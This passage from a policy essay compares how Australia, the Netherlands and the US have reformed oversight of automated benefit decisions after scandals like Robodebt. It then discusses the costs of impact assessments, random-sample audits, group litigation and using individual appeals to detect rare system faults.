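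Reform of the tribunal moved faster. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024, with a panel for cases that raise issues of wider importance. Its president is responsible for telling ministers and agencies about systemic problems in its caseload, a job nobody had during Robodebt. An agency could still ignore the president's warning.

#### The Netherlands

The Dutch have concentrated on how strictly officials and judges apply the law. In February 2022, the Council of State said it would examine more closely whether a decision's effects were disproportionate to its purpose. In early 2024, the government consulted on changing the general law on administrative decisions to make public bodies more responsive and give people more room to correct mistakes.

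This would address the harshness that ruined families in the childcare benefits scandal better than auditing the risk model would. It would do less to reveal a hidden pattern, because officials and judges would still consider proportionality one family at a time.

#### The United States

Federal agencies have had the most direct instructions. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, required them to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who oversee it. They had to give people affected by its decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements.

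The memorandum combines an individual remedy with a systemic one, but both depend on the agency. The agency decides whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, and so whether the rules apply. Its chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular system. A claimant can't ordinarily sue to enforce an instruction from the budget office, so she has no easy way to correct the error if the agency wrongly leaves a system off the list.

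### Duplication, delay and the individual's own case

Britain already has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and regulators told the Joint Committee that they needed more money and closer cooperation. Another regulator could make things worse by competing for the same few technical specialists and giving the others an excuse to wait for it to act. The case for a new body is stronger if it does the technical work for all of them, so that the ICO and the EHRC can each ask it to test a system without hiring their own team.

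Requiring assessments can also slow services. In the Hansard debates on Clement-Jones's bill, Viscount Camrose objected that reassessing a system after every update was impractical because some systems change daily, and that assessments before purchase might slow procurement. Baroness Lane-Fox, who supported legislation, said Canada's version had been heavy and resource-intensive to introduce.

A hypothetical department that updates its software 200 times a year, and takes three days to assess each update, would need 600 working days a year, or nearly three full-time jobs. If it assessed only the ten updates that affect who gets flagged or how much people receive, it would need 30 days. But somebody has to identify those ten, and HMRC did not at first notice that it had widened its search of travel data. The department should therefore log every change and let an outside auditor check a sample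 of those it called minor.

Audits can also turn into formalities. Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants bodies to publish their impact assessments, partly so that the assessments don't become a box-ticking exercise. Publication helps if outsiders read them, but a department can publish a thorough assessment of a system that makes bad decisions. A better audit would decide a random sample of cases again from the original evidence and report how many decisions were wrong. Baroness Freeman, who had been responsible for online tools that predict cancer outcomes, told the Lords that medical-device rules had required evidence that those tools worked. She didn't think current law adequately governed tools for financial or judicial decisions.

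Handling cases together can keep the people with the most to explain from being heard. Lawyers pick a claimant with simple facts for a pilot case, and the ruling may not fit someone whose facts are more complicated. If Denise's were the pilot case, the court might decide only what happens when two wage reports are identical. The department could then say that the ruling did not cover a man whose employer sent a wrong figure and then a corrected one, even though his problem is similar. He should be able to leave the group and make his own case.

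Departments also need individual complaints to find the rarer faults. If a fault affects 200 of a million decisions, an auditor who examines 500 at random has only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing an example. If 7% of those 200 people appeal, the department will have 14 files, each from someone who knows something it doesn't. Adding a short code to each file to record why the original decision was wrong would take a clerk perhaps a minute and let an analyst find all 14.
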